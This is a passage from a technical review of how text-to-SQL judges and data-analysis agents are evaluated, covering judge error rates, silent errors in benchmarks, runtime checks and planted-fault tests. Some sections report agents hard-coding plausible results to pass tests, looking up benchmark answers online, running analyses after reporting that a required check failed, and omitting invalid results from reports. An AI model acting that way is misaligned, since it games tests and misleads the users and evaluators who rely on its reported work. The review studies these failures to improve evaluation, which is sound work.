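| The check | The user asked only about completed orders | Query A returns 350 |
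| Verdict | reject | reject |

Either method could also miss the error. If the model translates query A as "What is the revenue from the North?", the comparison may treat "revenue" as implying completed orders and give the translation a 4. If the invented tables contain no cancelled order in the North, query A returns 300 and passes. Query C is probably harder to catch with round-trip critique, because a description such as "the total amount of completed orders in the North" doesn't reveal that a join counts some orders twice.

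Synthetic execution can also reject a correct query when the invented data don't follow the database's conventions. If the model writes "Completed" with a capital letter, query B returns no rows and fails. In a real case, the question was about the average height of neutral superheroes, and the invented table recorded missing heights as −1.

Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues ran the methods with Gemini 2.5 Pro on reference queries and generated queries from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark. They labelled the generated queries by execution accuracy.

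| Method | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| Reject if either of the last two objects | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| Reject if any of the three objects | 36.4% | 32.6% |

The combination of methods in the last row produced the paper's headline figure, flagging 64% of a strong generator's errors, but it also flagged nearly a third of the queries labelled correct. The generator was right 73% of the time, so among every 100 of its queries the combination would flag about 17 of the 27 wrong ones and 24 of the 73 right ones, which means more than half of the warnings would be false alarms.

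Some of these false alarms were justified because the reference query was at fault. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues examined 90 reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and found problems with 63. From this sample, they estimate that synthetic execution alone rejects about 4% of truly correct queries, with a 99% confidence interval of 2% to 9%, and accepts about 41% of wrong ones. They give no corrected estimate for the combination, so its 32.6% is probably too high by an unknown amount. The 63 problems also include ambiguous questions, for which a user might have accepted the rejected query.

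The two new methods seem to catch different mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.658 × 0.595 = 39% of the wrong queries, and the measured figure was 40%. Many of the wrong queries that both accepted left out a requested column or had filters that were too broad. Running both methods takes more than 90 seconds per query, compared with 8 seconds for a direct critique.

### Scoring a system in production

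A company may want to follow the quality of its text-to-SQL system over time without running extra queries. Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, propose STEF, a score from 0 to 100 that needs neither a reference query nor a schema. A language model reads the user's question, the system's own rewording of it, and the generated query. It lists the filters, columns and calculations that the question asks for and those that the query contains, and then compares the lists. The score is

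score = (F + V + L) / 10 · 100 · M

- F is 5 if all the required filters are present, 4 if the query also has extra filters, 3 if some are missing and 0 if all are missing.
- V is 5, 3, 2 or 0, for the verdicts "correct", "likely correct", "potentially incorrect" and "incorrect".
- L adds 1 point if the company has listed the extra filters as harmless.
- M is 1 if the judge's stated confidence is at least 0.85, 0.8 if it is at least 0.65, and 0.5 otherwise.

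Query A has the region filter but not the status filter, so F is 3. With a confident verdict of "potentially incorrect", the score is (3 + 2) / 10 · 100 = 50, and STEF would send the query to a person for review.

The company's settings can hide the same error. STEF lets a company list filters for the judge to ignore, such as one that the application adds automatically. If the shop put `status` on that list, query A could score 100. The judge also has no schema. Query C alone doesn't show that an order can have several items, so the judge would have to guess that the join repeats rows.

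Arif and Singh offer little evidence that the score measures correctness. They chose the confidence thresholds using developers' labels, but they don't report how many labels they had or how well the scores agreed with them. They mainly report average scores for three systems (87.4, 82.1 and 91.3), which could be high because the systems are accurate or because the judge is lenient.

### Judges that share the generator's misreading

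Suppose the shop's manager asks only for "revenue from the North", and the shop counts only completed orders as revenue. A model that doesn't know this rule writes query A. If the judge doesn't know the rule either, it will find that the back-translated question matches the manager's, and the answer it invents will include cancelled orders, so both methods will accept query A. A separate copy of the same model, used as the judge, isn't influenced by the generator's reasoning, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

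Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, measured how well judges separate right from wrong queries on 800 BIRD questions, with execution accuracy as the standard. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries and reached 0.72 when judging them, while GPT-4o reached 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.78. All three did better than a score based on agreement among repeated samples. The scores from GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of only 0.43, and combining them raised the AUROC to 0.82, so judges from different companies evidently make partly different mistakes.

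A judge also needs to be at least as capable as the generator. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC fell to 0.68 when it judged queries written by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model to revise its own work was even less effective. After GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own queries, it was at least 90% confident in 99% of them, but only 47% were correct.

Shared misreadings may also affect benchmark scores. On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 scores 55.7% by execution accuracy and 88.9% by ROSE. Faulty references and ambiguous questions probably explain much of this difference. But ROSE's judge, o3, is also an OpenAI model, and it may accept some of GPT-5's misreadings because it shares them. Repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company would be a useful check.

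### Familiar-looking SQL

*Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?* (2024) tested whether models from Code Llama to GPT-4 could tell if two queries were equivalent. Nearly all did well on equivalent pairs and much worse on non-equivalent ones. Many of the non-equivalent pairs were students' answers that looked alike apart from a small mistake, as query A and the reference do. The models seem to have treated similar appearance as a sign of equivalence.

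An unfamiliar form can also lead judges to reject correct code. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues found that their judges sometimes rejected correct queries that used a different method, such as finding the largest value with `MAX` instead of sorting and keeping the top row. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, a team at Microsoft tried to reduce this problem by rewriting subqueries as joins before comparing queries with Miniature & Mull. The share of 80 equivalent pairs, constructed by the team, that the judge accepted rose from 61% to 95%, but the share of 80 non-equivalent pairs that it rejected fell from 90% to 84%.

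### Unstable verdicts and human labels

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair, so the Microsoft team ran it three times. If the verdicts differed, the team increased the total to five runs and took the majority verdict. Repetition helps with random variation but not with a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, found that a judge already in use was rejecting correct queries. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked queries about a telecom company's customers using the schema, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, but no reference. After analysts complained about its verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had rejected. It had wrongly rejected 148 of the 192 correct ones. In about two thirds of these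 cases, the result contained a code such as "E" or "z", and the judge treated only A to D as valid grades and faulted the query for not excluding the others. The codes were legitimate, and the question hadn't asked to exclude them.

They then tried four other prompts:

| Judge and prompt | κ | Correct queries rejected | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original prompt | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
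| Reason step by step | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| Detailed definitions of right and wrong | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
| No result rows | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Reject only clear violations | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, original prompt | 0.63 | 5% | 36% |

The judge had rejected most correct queries, but every new prompt made it accept most wrong ones instead. Someone measuring only false alarms would have thought the problem was solved. Replacing the model and keeping the original prompt worked better, with Qwen3.6-27B reaching a κ of 0.72 and Claude Opus 4.7 reaching 0.71.

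Adding a weak judge to a stronger one didn't help. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142. By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Claude all agreed on 90% of the queries, where their κ was 0.79. People would have to decide the remaining 10%.

These figures also depend on which queries are labelled. On 200 randomly chosen queries, the original judge's κ was 0.42, compared with 0.04 on disputed queries, and Qwen's was 0.94, compared with 0.72. A team needs random queries to measure how the judge performs in ordinary use and disputed ones to find where it fails. Comparing two good judges takes many more labels. Liu, Wu and Fang labelled 96 further queries on which Qwen and Claude disagreed. Qwen was right on 57 and Claude on 39, which was too close to show which was better. They estimate that they would need about 380 queries to detect a difference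 of 0.1 in κ reliably.

A judge's calibration on one database doesn't carry over to another. Claude rejected 1.6% of correct queries on the telecom customer database but 7.5% on BIRD's financial database, whose columns have names like "A3". GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 4.7% to 17.0%. Liu, Wu and Fang therefore label a new set of queries whenever the schema or the judge model changes.

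## Counting silent errors in data-analysis agents

A text-to-SQL judge has a single query to read, whereas a data-analysis agent may write several pieces of code to answer one question. The agent searches a folder for relevant files, works out what the columns mean, cleans and joins the tables, runs its calculations and reports a conclusion. Most users read only the conclusion, and most benchmarks grade only that.

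### How an early mistake reaches the final number

Suppose the shop's manager asks how much revenue each dollar of advertising brought in from 2021 to 2024. The agent finds yearly revenue in one file and yearly advertising costs in another. In the second file, somebody wrote "2022*" because that year's cost is an estimate.

| Year in revenue file | Revenue | Year in advertising file | Advertising |
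|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40,000 | 2021 | 4,000 |
| 2022 | 30,000 | 2022* | 9,000 |
| 2023 | 50,000 | 2023 | 5,000 |
| 2024 | 60,000 | 2024 | 6,000 |

The agent joins the files on the year. An inner join keeps only rows that have a match in both tables, so 2022 disappears. The agent then divides the remaining revenue, 150,000, by the remaining advertising, 15,000, and reports 10 dollars of revenue per dollar. The right answer is 180,000 / 24,000 = 7.5. Every step runs without an error, and the code after the join handles the rows it receives correctly, so someone who checked only the division would miss the mistake.

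Yan and colleagues found a real case of this kind, in which an agent's inner join ran without an error but dropped one year of data. The early mistake can also be about what a column means. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* gives the example of an agent that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date, so every later statistic describes the wrong patients.

### How three benchmarks score the final answer

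Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025), in *KramaBench*, collected 104 tasks based on published studies and reports in six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfire prevention. For each task, the agent has to find the right files in that field's collection, which ranges from 5 files in archaeology to 1,556 in astronomy. Two people who had not designed a task independently rebuilt its solution, and they reworded the task if it was ambiguous. The score depends on the kind of answer:

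| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact number or text | 1 if it matches, otherwise 0 |
| Text that allows different wording | 1 if an automatic check accepts it as a paraphrase, otherwise 0 |
| Approximate number | 1 / (1 + relative error) |
| List | F1 |

The rule for approximate numbers is generous. If the shop's revenue counted as an approximate number, query C's total of 450 instead of 350 would have a relative error of 100/350 and score 0.78.

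Scores on KramaBench have risen quickly. In 2025, Lai and colleagues' own agent reached 22.1% with OpenAI's o3. In the conference version of the paper, Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) reported 55% for the best system. By October 2026, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured 82.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.0% for GPT-6 Astra with a plain agent. Yan and colleagues reported that human experts scored 76.8%.

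*DA-Code* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 tasks in data cleaning, exploratory analysis and machine learning. The agent can use Python, SQL and Bash. A script runs the agent's code and compares the resulting tables, charts and model outputs with the expected ones (*Counsel*, 2026). The highest of the seven scores that Yan and colleagues measured was 52.9%.

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) contains 450 questions drawn from the work of analysts at Adyen, a payments company. Each answer is a number, a short text or a list. A script marks it right or wrong, ignoring differences such as currency symbols and allowing a tiny tolerance for rounding. The 378 hard questions usually require rules from a written manual as well as the payment data. An agent that ignores the manual and writes ordinary SQL gets what *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026)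 calls "a clean, wrong number".

The best model in Egg and colleagues' tests, o4-mini, answered 14.55% of the hard questions correctly. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* puts the credible named entries on the public leaderboard since then at about 20% to 26%, and Yan and colleagues' own system reached 47.1%. High scores on this benchmark need some scrutiny, because Yan and colleagues also recovered 59 hard answers from public sources. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has a separate list of validated results, but the organisers closed it to new entries while they prepared a second version of the benchmark.

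### What a score of zero hides

On a question with one exact answer, an agent scores zero whether its program crashes, it declines to answer, or it confidently reports a wrong number. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from web browsing, where an agent that abstains gets the same zero as one that leaks the user's credit card details. Runs that hit a time limit also score zero, so *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) counts wrong answers separately from runs that stopped at a step limit or never gave a final answer.

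A better score can even come with more wrong results. For DA-Code, Yan and colleagues report both the average score and the share of tasks on which an agent produced a result. The difference between the two is the credit that the agent lost on results it did deliver:

| Agent | Average score | Tasks without a result | Credit lost on delivered results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-Agent | 43.6% | 10.0% | 46.4 points |
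| DS-STAR | 46.4% | 3.2% | 50.4 points |
| RADAR | 52.9% | 1.6% | 45.5 points |

DS-STAR scored higher than DA-Agent but would also have given a user more faulty output. RADAR scored 9.3 points higher than DA-Agent, and most of this gain came from tasks on which DA-Agent had delivered nothing.

Retries after a crash can turn a visible failure into a silent one. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In one condition, an agent whose code failed received diagnostics and tried again. This happened in 20 of 90 runs. All 20 then produced an output, but only 14 were correct and the other six were silent errors. Across the study's four conditions, the share of executable outputs that were silently wrong ranged from 64.8% in the worst condition to 20.7% in the best. The main improvement came from choosing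 the right filters. Most of the remaining errors were tables of the wrong shape and numbers in the wrong unit.

### The audit in Fail Loudly

Yan and colleagues examined what lay behind the zeros on all three benchmarks, a total of 1,054 tasks. They concentrated on DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against the results of its code. It scored zero on 580 tasks:

- On 405 tasks (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure.
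- On 84 tasks, it delivered nothing usable.
- The remaining 91 zeros fit neither description. The paper calls them other failures and doesn't explain them.

They gave each silent error one main cause from a list of five. An agent working for the shop could make all of them:

| Category | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | The agent includes cancelled orders, as query A does |
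| Wrong transformation | A join drops 2022 or counts an order twice |
| Wrong calculation | The agent reports the mean when the manager asked for the median |
| Wrong output | The agent calculates the right figures but returns the wrong column |
| Fabricated or unsupported data | The agent fills in a missing cost with an invented number |

The merge described earlier, which turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows, is a transformation error. DS-STAR's checking did not prevent most of these failures. This fits the evidence that model judges often miss an error if they share the misunderstanding that caused it.

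### Checks that run while the agent works

RADAR, the system that Yan and colleagues built, tries to catch some of these errors before they reach the answer. It doesn't try to decide whether an analysis is right. It compares individual operations with what the agent has already observed in the data, in three stages:

1. **Exploration.** RADAR makes a record of each file's columns and typical contents, and notes whether it inspected the whole file or only part of it. It groups related files, such as one file per year, so that the agent is less likely to overlook one.
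2. **Recorded operations.** The agent works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a query or submitting an answer. Each operation names its inputs, and RADAR records the result's columns and number of rows.
3. **Validation.** Before a query runs, RADAR checks it against these records. It can reject the query and explain why, or let it run and comment on the result.

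Suppose the agent filters the shop's orders with `status = 'complete'`, but the table contains only "completed" and "cancelled". RADAR rejects the filter only if the agent has already obtained a complete list of the column's values. Let d be the number of different values in the column, L the list that the agent has seen, and τ the longest list that RADAR allows. The list is complete if

0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

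In other words, L contains no repeats and has as many values as the column. If the agent has seen only the first few rows, "complete" might occur further down, so RADAR lets the query run. This rule keeps RADAR from rejecting a correct filter just because the preview was too short.

Other checks reject a column name that doesn't exist and a join between two tables without a rule for pairing their rows. In the ranking task, RADAR stopped such a join before it could produce 25 rows, and the agent then paired the entries by rank. When a filtered or joined query returns no rows, RADAR shows the agent the relevant values but doesn't reject the result, because an empty result can be correct. In the case of the lost year, an inspection by the agent had revealed the gap, and RADAR's record of that inspection guided the repair.

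None of these checks would reject query A. Its one filter, `region = 'North'`, uses a value that exists, and nothing in the data shows that the manager wanted only completed orders. The results of the audit fit this limitation:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered answers | 12.4% | 3.7% |
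| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered answers | 17.6% | 15.6% |

These percentages imply that transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, roughly 70% of the total reduction. Errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161. RADAR is much better at preventing faulty joins than at detecting that the agent has chosen the wrong orders to count.

Yan and colleagues also removed parts of RADAR to find out which mattered. Without exploration, the agent started with only basic information about the files, such as their names. Removing validation took away the checks, feedback and automatic repairs.

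| | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABStep | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RADAR | 72.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 289 |
| Without exploration | 61.6% | 48.9% | 44.2% | 409 |
| Without validation | 64.6% | 50.6% | 42.2% | 377 |
| DS-STAR | 48.4% | 46.4% | 32.9% | 405 |

Both parts help. RADAR without exploration also scored higher than DS-STAR on every benchmark, but it made slightly more silent errors. It probably turned some of DS-STAR's visible failures into right answers and others into wrong ones, as the retries did in the Eurostat study. Someone comparing only the benchmark scores would have thought it was the safer system.

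### How far to trust these counts

Yan and colleagues built RADAR and also carried out the audit in which it did better. They don't say who labelled the errors, how the labellers decided, or whether they knew which system had produced a result. But the labels can't explain the whole improvement, because scores on DABStep's hard questions also rose from 22.8% to 47.1% under the benchmark's own scoring, and it is fairly easy to tell whether an agent delivered anything. Sorting errors into the five categories takes more judgment, so the fall in transformation errors is less certain than the fall in total failures.

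The audit also treats the benchmarks' answers as correct, so it can count a correct result as a silent error when the answer key is wrong. Audits of BIRD found faults in about half of its questions, and the literature appears to contain no comparable audit of these three benchmarks. *Counsel* inspected DA-Code by hand and used only the two subsets it considered most reliable.

Some of the zeros may also be harmless. Egg and colleagues found many DABStep failures where the agent used the wrong format, such as a sentence instead of a number or the wrong separator in a list. RADAR checks the type of an answer before the agent submits it, and output errors fell by 45.7%. Part of that fall may reflect better formatting rather than more accurate analysis.

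Other choices make the count too low. The audit covers only runs that scored exactly zero, but KramaBench and DA-Code award partial credit, so a list with one wrong entry can score well above zero and still mislead its reader. The published figures imply that about 326 of DS-STAR's runs on these two benchmarks scored above zero, with scores adding up to only about 282. At least roughly 44 runs must therefore have received partial credit. Some of these may have produced machine-learning models with mediocre accuracy, which is a different problem, but others probably contain silent errors. Under KramaBench's original formula, a wrong approximate number never scores exactly zero, so an audit of zeros would miss it.

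The 405 silent errors are also not independent, because Egg and colleagues produced DABStep's 378 hard questions by varying names, dates and thresholds in 23 core questions. DS-STAR got about 292 of the 378 wrong, which is half of all its zeros. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* found that 294 questions in one set of 332 hard questions concerned fees. Misreading one fee rule could easily produce dozens of silent errors, and a system that read the rule correctly would avoid them all. The reduction from 405 to 289 is probably real, but it is stronger evidence of improvement on payment-fee questions than on data analysis in general.

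The audit used one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for every system. RADAR still led on KramaBench with GPT-5.6 Luna, at 73.8%, but its lead over the next best system shrank from 19 points to 13. Yan and colleagues give no count of silent errors for that model.

### What traces reveal

A trace is the full record of a run, including the code, the intermediate results and the agent's comments. Reading traces can reveal problems behind a passing score, which an audit of runs that scored zero can't find. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. They then analysed 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search for described behaviours.

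On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and SciCode, where they implement scientific algorithms, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. If the test accepts the value, the benchmark records a success even though the agent never did the calculation. On AssistantBench, which requires web research, agents found the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of searching. Like query A on the shop's four orders, a lucky guess gives the right answer by a method that will fail on other data.

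Traces also show that some zero scores aren't the agent's fault. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents that checked their results, for instance by writing tests or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation may not be causal, because a run that is already going well leaves more opportunity for checking.

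Kapoor and colleagues examined a sample of the flagged traces by hand. This check measures how often Docent's flags are right, but not how many cases Docent missed, so the true number of hard-coded results could be higher.

A faulty step in a trace doesn't always lead to a faulty conclusion. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) compared automatic scoring of the steps with the judgment of experts who read 60 of the agents' reports without knowing which agent had written them. On tasks where the agent was supposed to stop because the analysis wasn't justified, the agents followed the right steps in only 17% of cases, but the experts accepted 50% of the conclusions. Some agents had evidently run an invalid calculation and left it out of the report. On tasks where the agent was right to continue, 90% were correct by the step scoring but only 75% by the experts' judgment. An audit of silent errors therefore needs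 to check both the trace and the final report.

### The strongest models of 2026

No published audit seems to divide the failures of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra into silent errors and non-deliveries. Their KramaBench scores suggest they make far fewer silent errors than DS-STAR did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With a plain agent, both models score higher than RADAR did with the weaker model, so using a stronger model may help more than adding checks.

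It's also unclear how much RADAR's checks would help the strongest models. *Same Context, Different Agents* tested a different aid, a semantic layer that gives the agent written definitions of the data. The layer raised KramaBench scores by 7.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.8 for GPT-5.5, but lowered them by 0.9 for Opus 5.5 and 1.4 for GPT-6 Astra. RADAR's checks might show the same pattern, although they address different mistakes.

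High final scores don't show that the models worked in the expected way. KramaBench also lists steps that any correct solution should contain, and a model judge checks the agent's code for them. The judge found 35.8% of these steps in Opus 5.5's code and 45.7% in GPT-6 Astra's. In 2025, o3 scored 41.6% on this measure but only 22.1% on its final answers. The newer models may have found shorter valid solutions, or the judge may miss steps that look different from the annotators' versions. Some answers may also come from memory, since the tasks are based on published studies. In Lai and colleagues' first tests, models did fairly well on some wildfire questions without seeing any data.

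Models still make many mistakes on newer tasks. In *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark of 410 tasks over mixed collections of files, Grok 4.5 scored highest of six models with 66.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 64.6%. All six failed the same 76 tasks. In SpotIt's tests, unanimous disagreement with a reference usually meant the reference was wrong, so these 76 tasks are worth checking for faulty reference answers as well as difficult questions.

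Opus 5.5's shortfall on KramaBench is equivalent to about 18 failed tasks out of 104. That is a small enough number that two people could independently read every imperfect run, including those with partial credit, and record whether the agent gave any sign of failure.

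## Planting faults that a careful agent should notice

Researchers can plant a fault in an agent's task, a method software testers call fault injection. Because they already know what the fault is and where it is, they don't have to find mistakes and decide whether they are real, as they would when auditing ordinary runs. They run the agent on a clean task and on a copy with one known fault, leaving the evidence that would reveal the fault within the agent's reach. They then record whether the agent checks, whether its answer changes, and whether it tells the user.

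Suppose the shop's manager asks which region earned more from completed orders. The orders table gives 350 for the North and 120 for the South. The researcher places a small program between the database and the agent to swap the labels, so the agent receives 350 for the South and 120 for the North. The table is unchanged, and the agent can read its rows at any time.

| What the agent does | Answer | Accuracy |
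|---|---|---|
| Repeats the swapped result | South | 0 |
| Runs another query, gets swapped labels again, and keeps its answer | South | 0 |
| Reports that the figures conflict and names no region | none | 0 |
| Reads the rows and corrects the result | North | 1 |

The first three agents all score zero on accuracy, although the third doesn't mislead the manager. The first two also need different remedies, because one didn't check and the other had only a faulty source to check against. Without the planted fault, all four might answer "North".

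### Tools that return wrong results

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, ToxicBench. It has 131 tasks, mostly on invented tables of 3 to 12 rows about sales, campaigns, inventory and clinics. A proxy program runs the real tool, alters its output and passes on only the altered version. Some alterations affect numbers. The proxy may multiply a total, reverse the sign of a change, use the wrong denominator, or leave out a filter, as query A does. Others affect meaning, for example by swapping two labels or two columns' definitions, supplying an outdated data dictionary, or retrieving passages that support a wrong conclusion.

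Tao and Yin count a run as blind compliance when the agent's final answer matches the corrupted result and the agent neither mentioned a problem nor gathered new evidence. A run counts as a recovery when the agent mentioned a problem or gathered new evidence and then answered correctly. Both rates are calculated only over runs in which the agent actually received a corrupted output.

They tested three models on 34 numerical tasks and 24 tasks about meaning, using three software frameworks for running agents. These are the averages over the frameworks:

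| Model | Numerical: right when clean | Right when corrupted | Blind compliance | Meaning: right when clean | Right when corrupted | Blind compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 49% | 62% | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 20% | 94% | 85% | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% | 40% | 100% | 67% | 35% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude look equally good on clean numerical tasks and differ only on the corrupted versions. The framework also matters, since GPT-5.4-mini got 32% of the corrupted numerical tasks right with LangGraph and 62% with smolagents.

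In a larger test of 118 tasks with GPT, agents recovered in only 15% to 33% of the runs that contained a corrupted output, depending on the framework. Checking and recovery also varied with the type of fault. Averaged over all the models and frameworks, agents made a fresh check in 21% of runs with swapped labels and recovered in 21%. With an outdated data dictionary, they checked in 67% and recovered in 65%. The recovery rates were close to the checking rates, which suggests that the main problem was failing to check.

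### The control of an ordinary second attempt

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to verify its answer. But verification gives the agent a second look at the data, which might help without any instruction to verify. Tao and Yin therefore compared four methods, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Method | Right on 118 corrupted tasks | Human grading of 20 tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 80% | 17 s |
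| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 100% | 36 s |
| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% | 100% | 34 s |
| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% | 95% | 40 s |

The ordinary second attempt did at least as well as the two methods with explicit checking. Researchers who compared only the checklist with a single attempt would have credited the checklist with an improvement that an ordinary second attempt also achieves.

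However, the second method's lead over the third is doubtful. On the 20 tasks that people also graded, the third method got 80% from the automatic scorer and 100% from the human graders, so the scorer evidently missed some right answers.

A retry works so well in this experiment because the proxy corrupts only the first suitable output, so any later query returns clean data. Tao and Yin tested this explanation on 24 tasks from three public tables. When the second attempt had clean evidence, a plain retry succeeded in 48 of 48 cases and a review of the first answer in 47. When the second attempt had only corrupted evidence, neither method ever succeeded.

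One-shot corruption resembles a temporary glitch. A bug in a unit conversion would normally return the same wrong number every time, which is closer to Tao and Yin's experiments with repeated corruption. In those experiments, the proxy altered each suitable output with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent adopted a corrupted answer after checking.

In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check also returned corrupted data. The other 23 included at least one clean check, but an automatic search found the correct answer in only one of them. These runs therefore don't show that the agents ignored the truth. An agent can't correct a result if all its sources contain the same error, so a planted fault is a fair test only if some clean evidence remains.

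### Old, contradictory, irrelevant and empty data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers plant faults in the tool responses their agents receive. It connects to an agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. AgentCheck first runs the agent normally and stores every tool response. It then reruns the agent with the stored responses, replacing one with a faulty version. If the developer adds a safeguard, a third run repeats the same fault to test whether the safeguard helps.

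The tool comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations, including two that use Gemini, and sorted the faults into three groups of 40 scenarios:

| Agent | Tool failures | Bad data | Security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini-ZS | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini-ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
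| Llama | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Most of the agents handled tool failures (timeouts, error messages, refused permissions and changed field names) almost perfectly. Every agent scored lowest on bad data, meaning responses that were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with the year. Three of the five agents still reported the figure as current.

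Empty responses were especially difficult for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama, which each passed one of ten scenarios. An agent passes if it treats an empty response as missing information rather than a negative finding. For example, if a search for complaints about an order returns nothing, the agent shouldn't tell the manager that nobody complained.

The safeguards that Mazumder and Lia tried on Llama helped mainly with visible failures. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Its score on out-of-date data stayed at 3 or 4 with every safeguard. A retry can fix a lost connection, but the agent can only recognise an old census figure by comparing the figure's date with the question.

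Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves but adapted many of the tool failures and security attacks from other benchmarks. The size of the gap between groups may therefore partly reflect how hard they made each scenario, so they describe their findings as a hypothesis. But ToxicBench's results suggest the same thing, and so do the many normal-looking wrong results that Yan and colleagues found without planting faults.

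### Analyses that should not go ahead

Sometimes the data are genuine but don't justify the next step. *DMAIC-Bench* tests whether agents stop in such cases. Its 97 tasks imitate industrial quality-control projects, in which one analysis must often succeed before another makes sense. A factory that wants to know why its parts vary in size, for instance, has to check its measuring gauge first. The analysis may go ahead only if

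gauge's share of the measured variation ≤ 0.30 and number of distinguishable categories ≥ 5

The benchmark generates different data for the same point in a project. The agent should continue if the gauge passes (a go case) and stop or take another route if it fails (a no-go case). An agent can't score well on both kinds of case by always continuing or always stopping.

Thirteen models took the right route in 92% of the go cases but 19% of the matching no-go cases. They made 548 errors in the no-go cases. In 174 of these, the agent computed the check, correctly reported that it had failed, and then ran the forbidden analysis anyway.

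This gap of 73 percentage points comes from route scoring, which counts any forbidden calculation in the run's record as an error, even if the agent didn't use the result. Quality-control experts also judged the conclusions of 60 reports. They found 75% of the go cases and 50% of the no-go cases right, a gap of 25 points, compared with 73 points under route scoring of the same reports.

The gap between go and no-go cases shrank because the experts accepted some no-go reports that route scoring had failed and rejected some go reports that it had passed. In 17 of the 32 failed no-go reports they read, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, it left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. In the rejected go reports, the agent had followed the right route but claimed more than the evidence supported.

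The expert figures matter more for silent errors, because a calculation can't mislead readers if the report doesn't use it. But these figures are less precise, since only 20 of the reports were go cases, and in four of those the experts disagreed with the benchmark about whether the analysis should go ahead. The experts' judgments imply that reports rely on invalid evidence in about 47% of no-go cases, with a confidence interval of 31% to 61%.

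Perhaps the agents continued because they thought they had to finish. *DMAIC-Bench* tested this by adding an instruction that a justified stop counts as completing the task:

| Agent | No-go right: before → after | Go right: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

GPT-6 Astra improved most on no-go cases, but it also stopped more often on go cases, where it should have continued. Claude Fable 5.1 improved less on no-go cases, without an increase in unnecessary stops. Testing only no-go cases would have missed this difference.

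### Tasks with more than one reasonable reading

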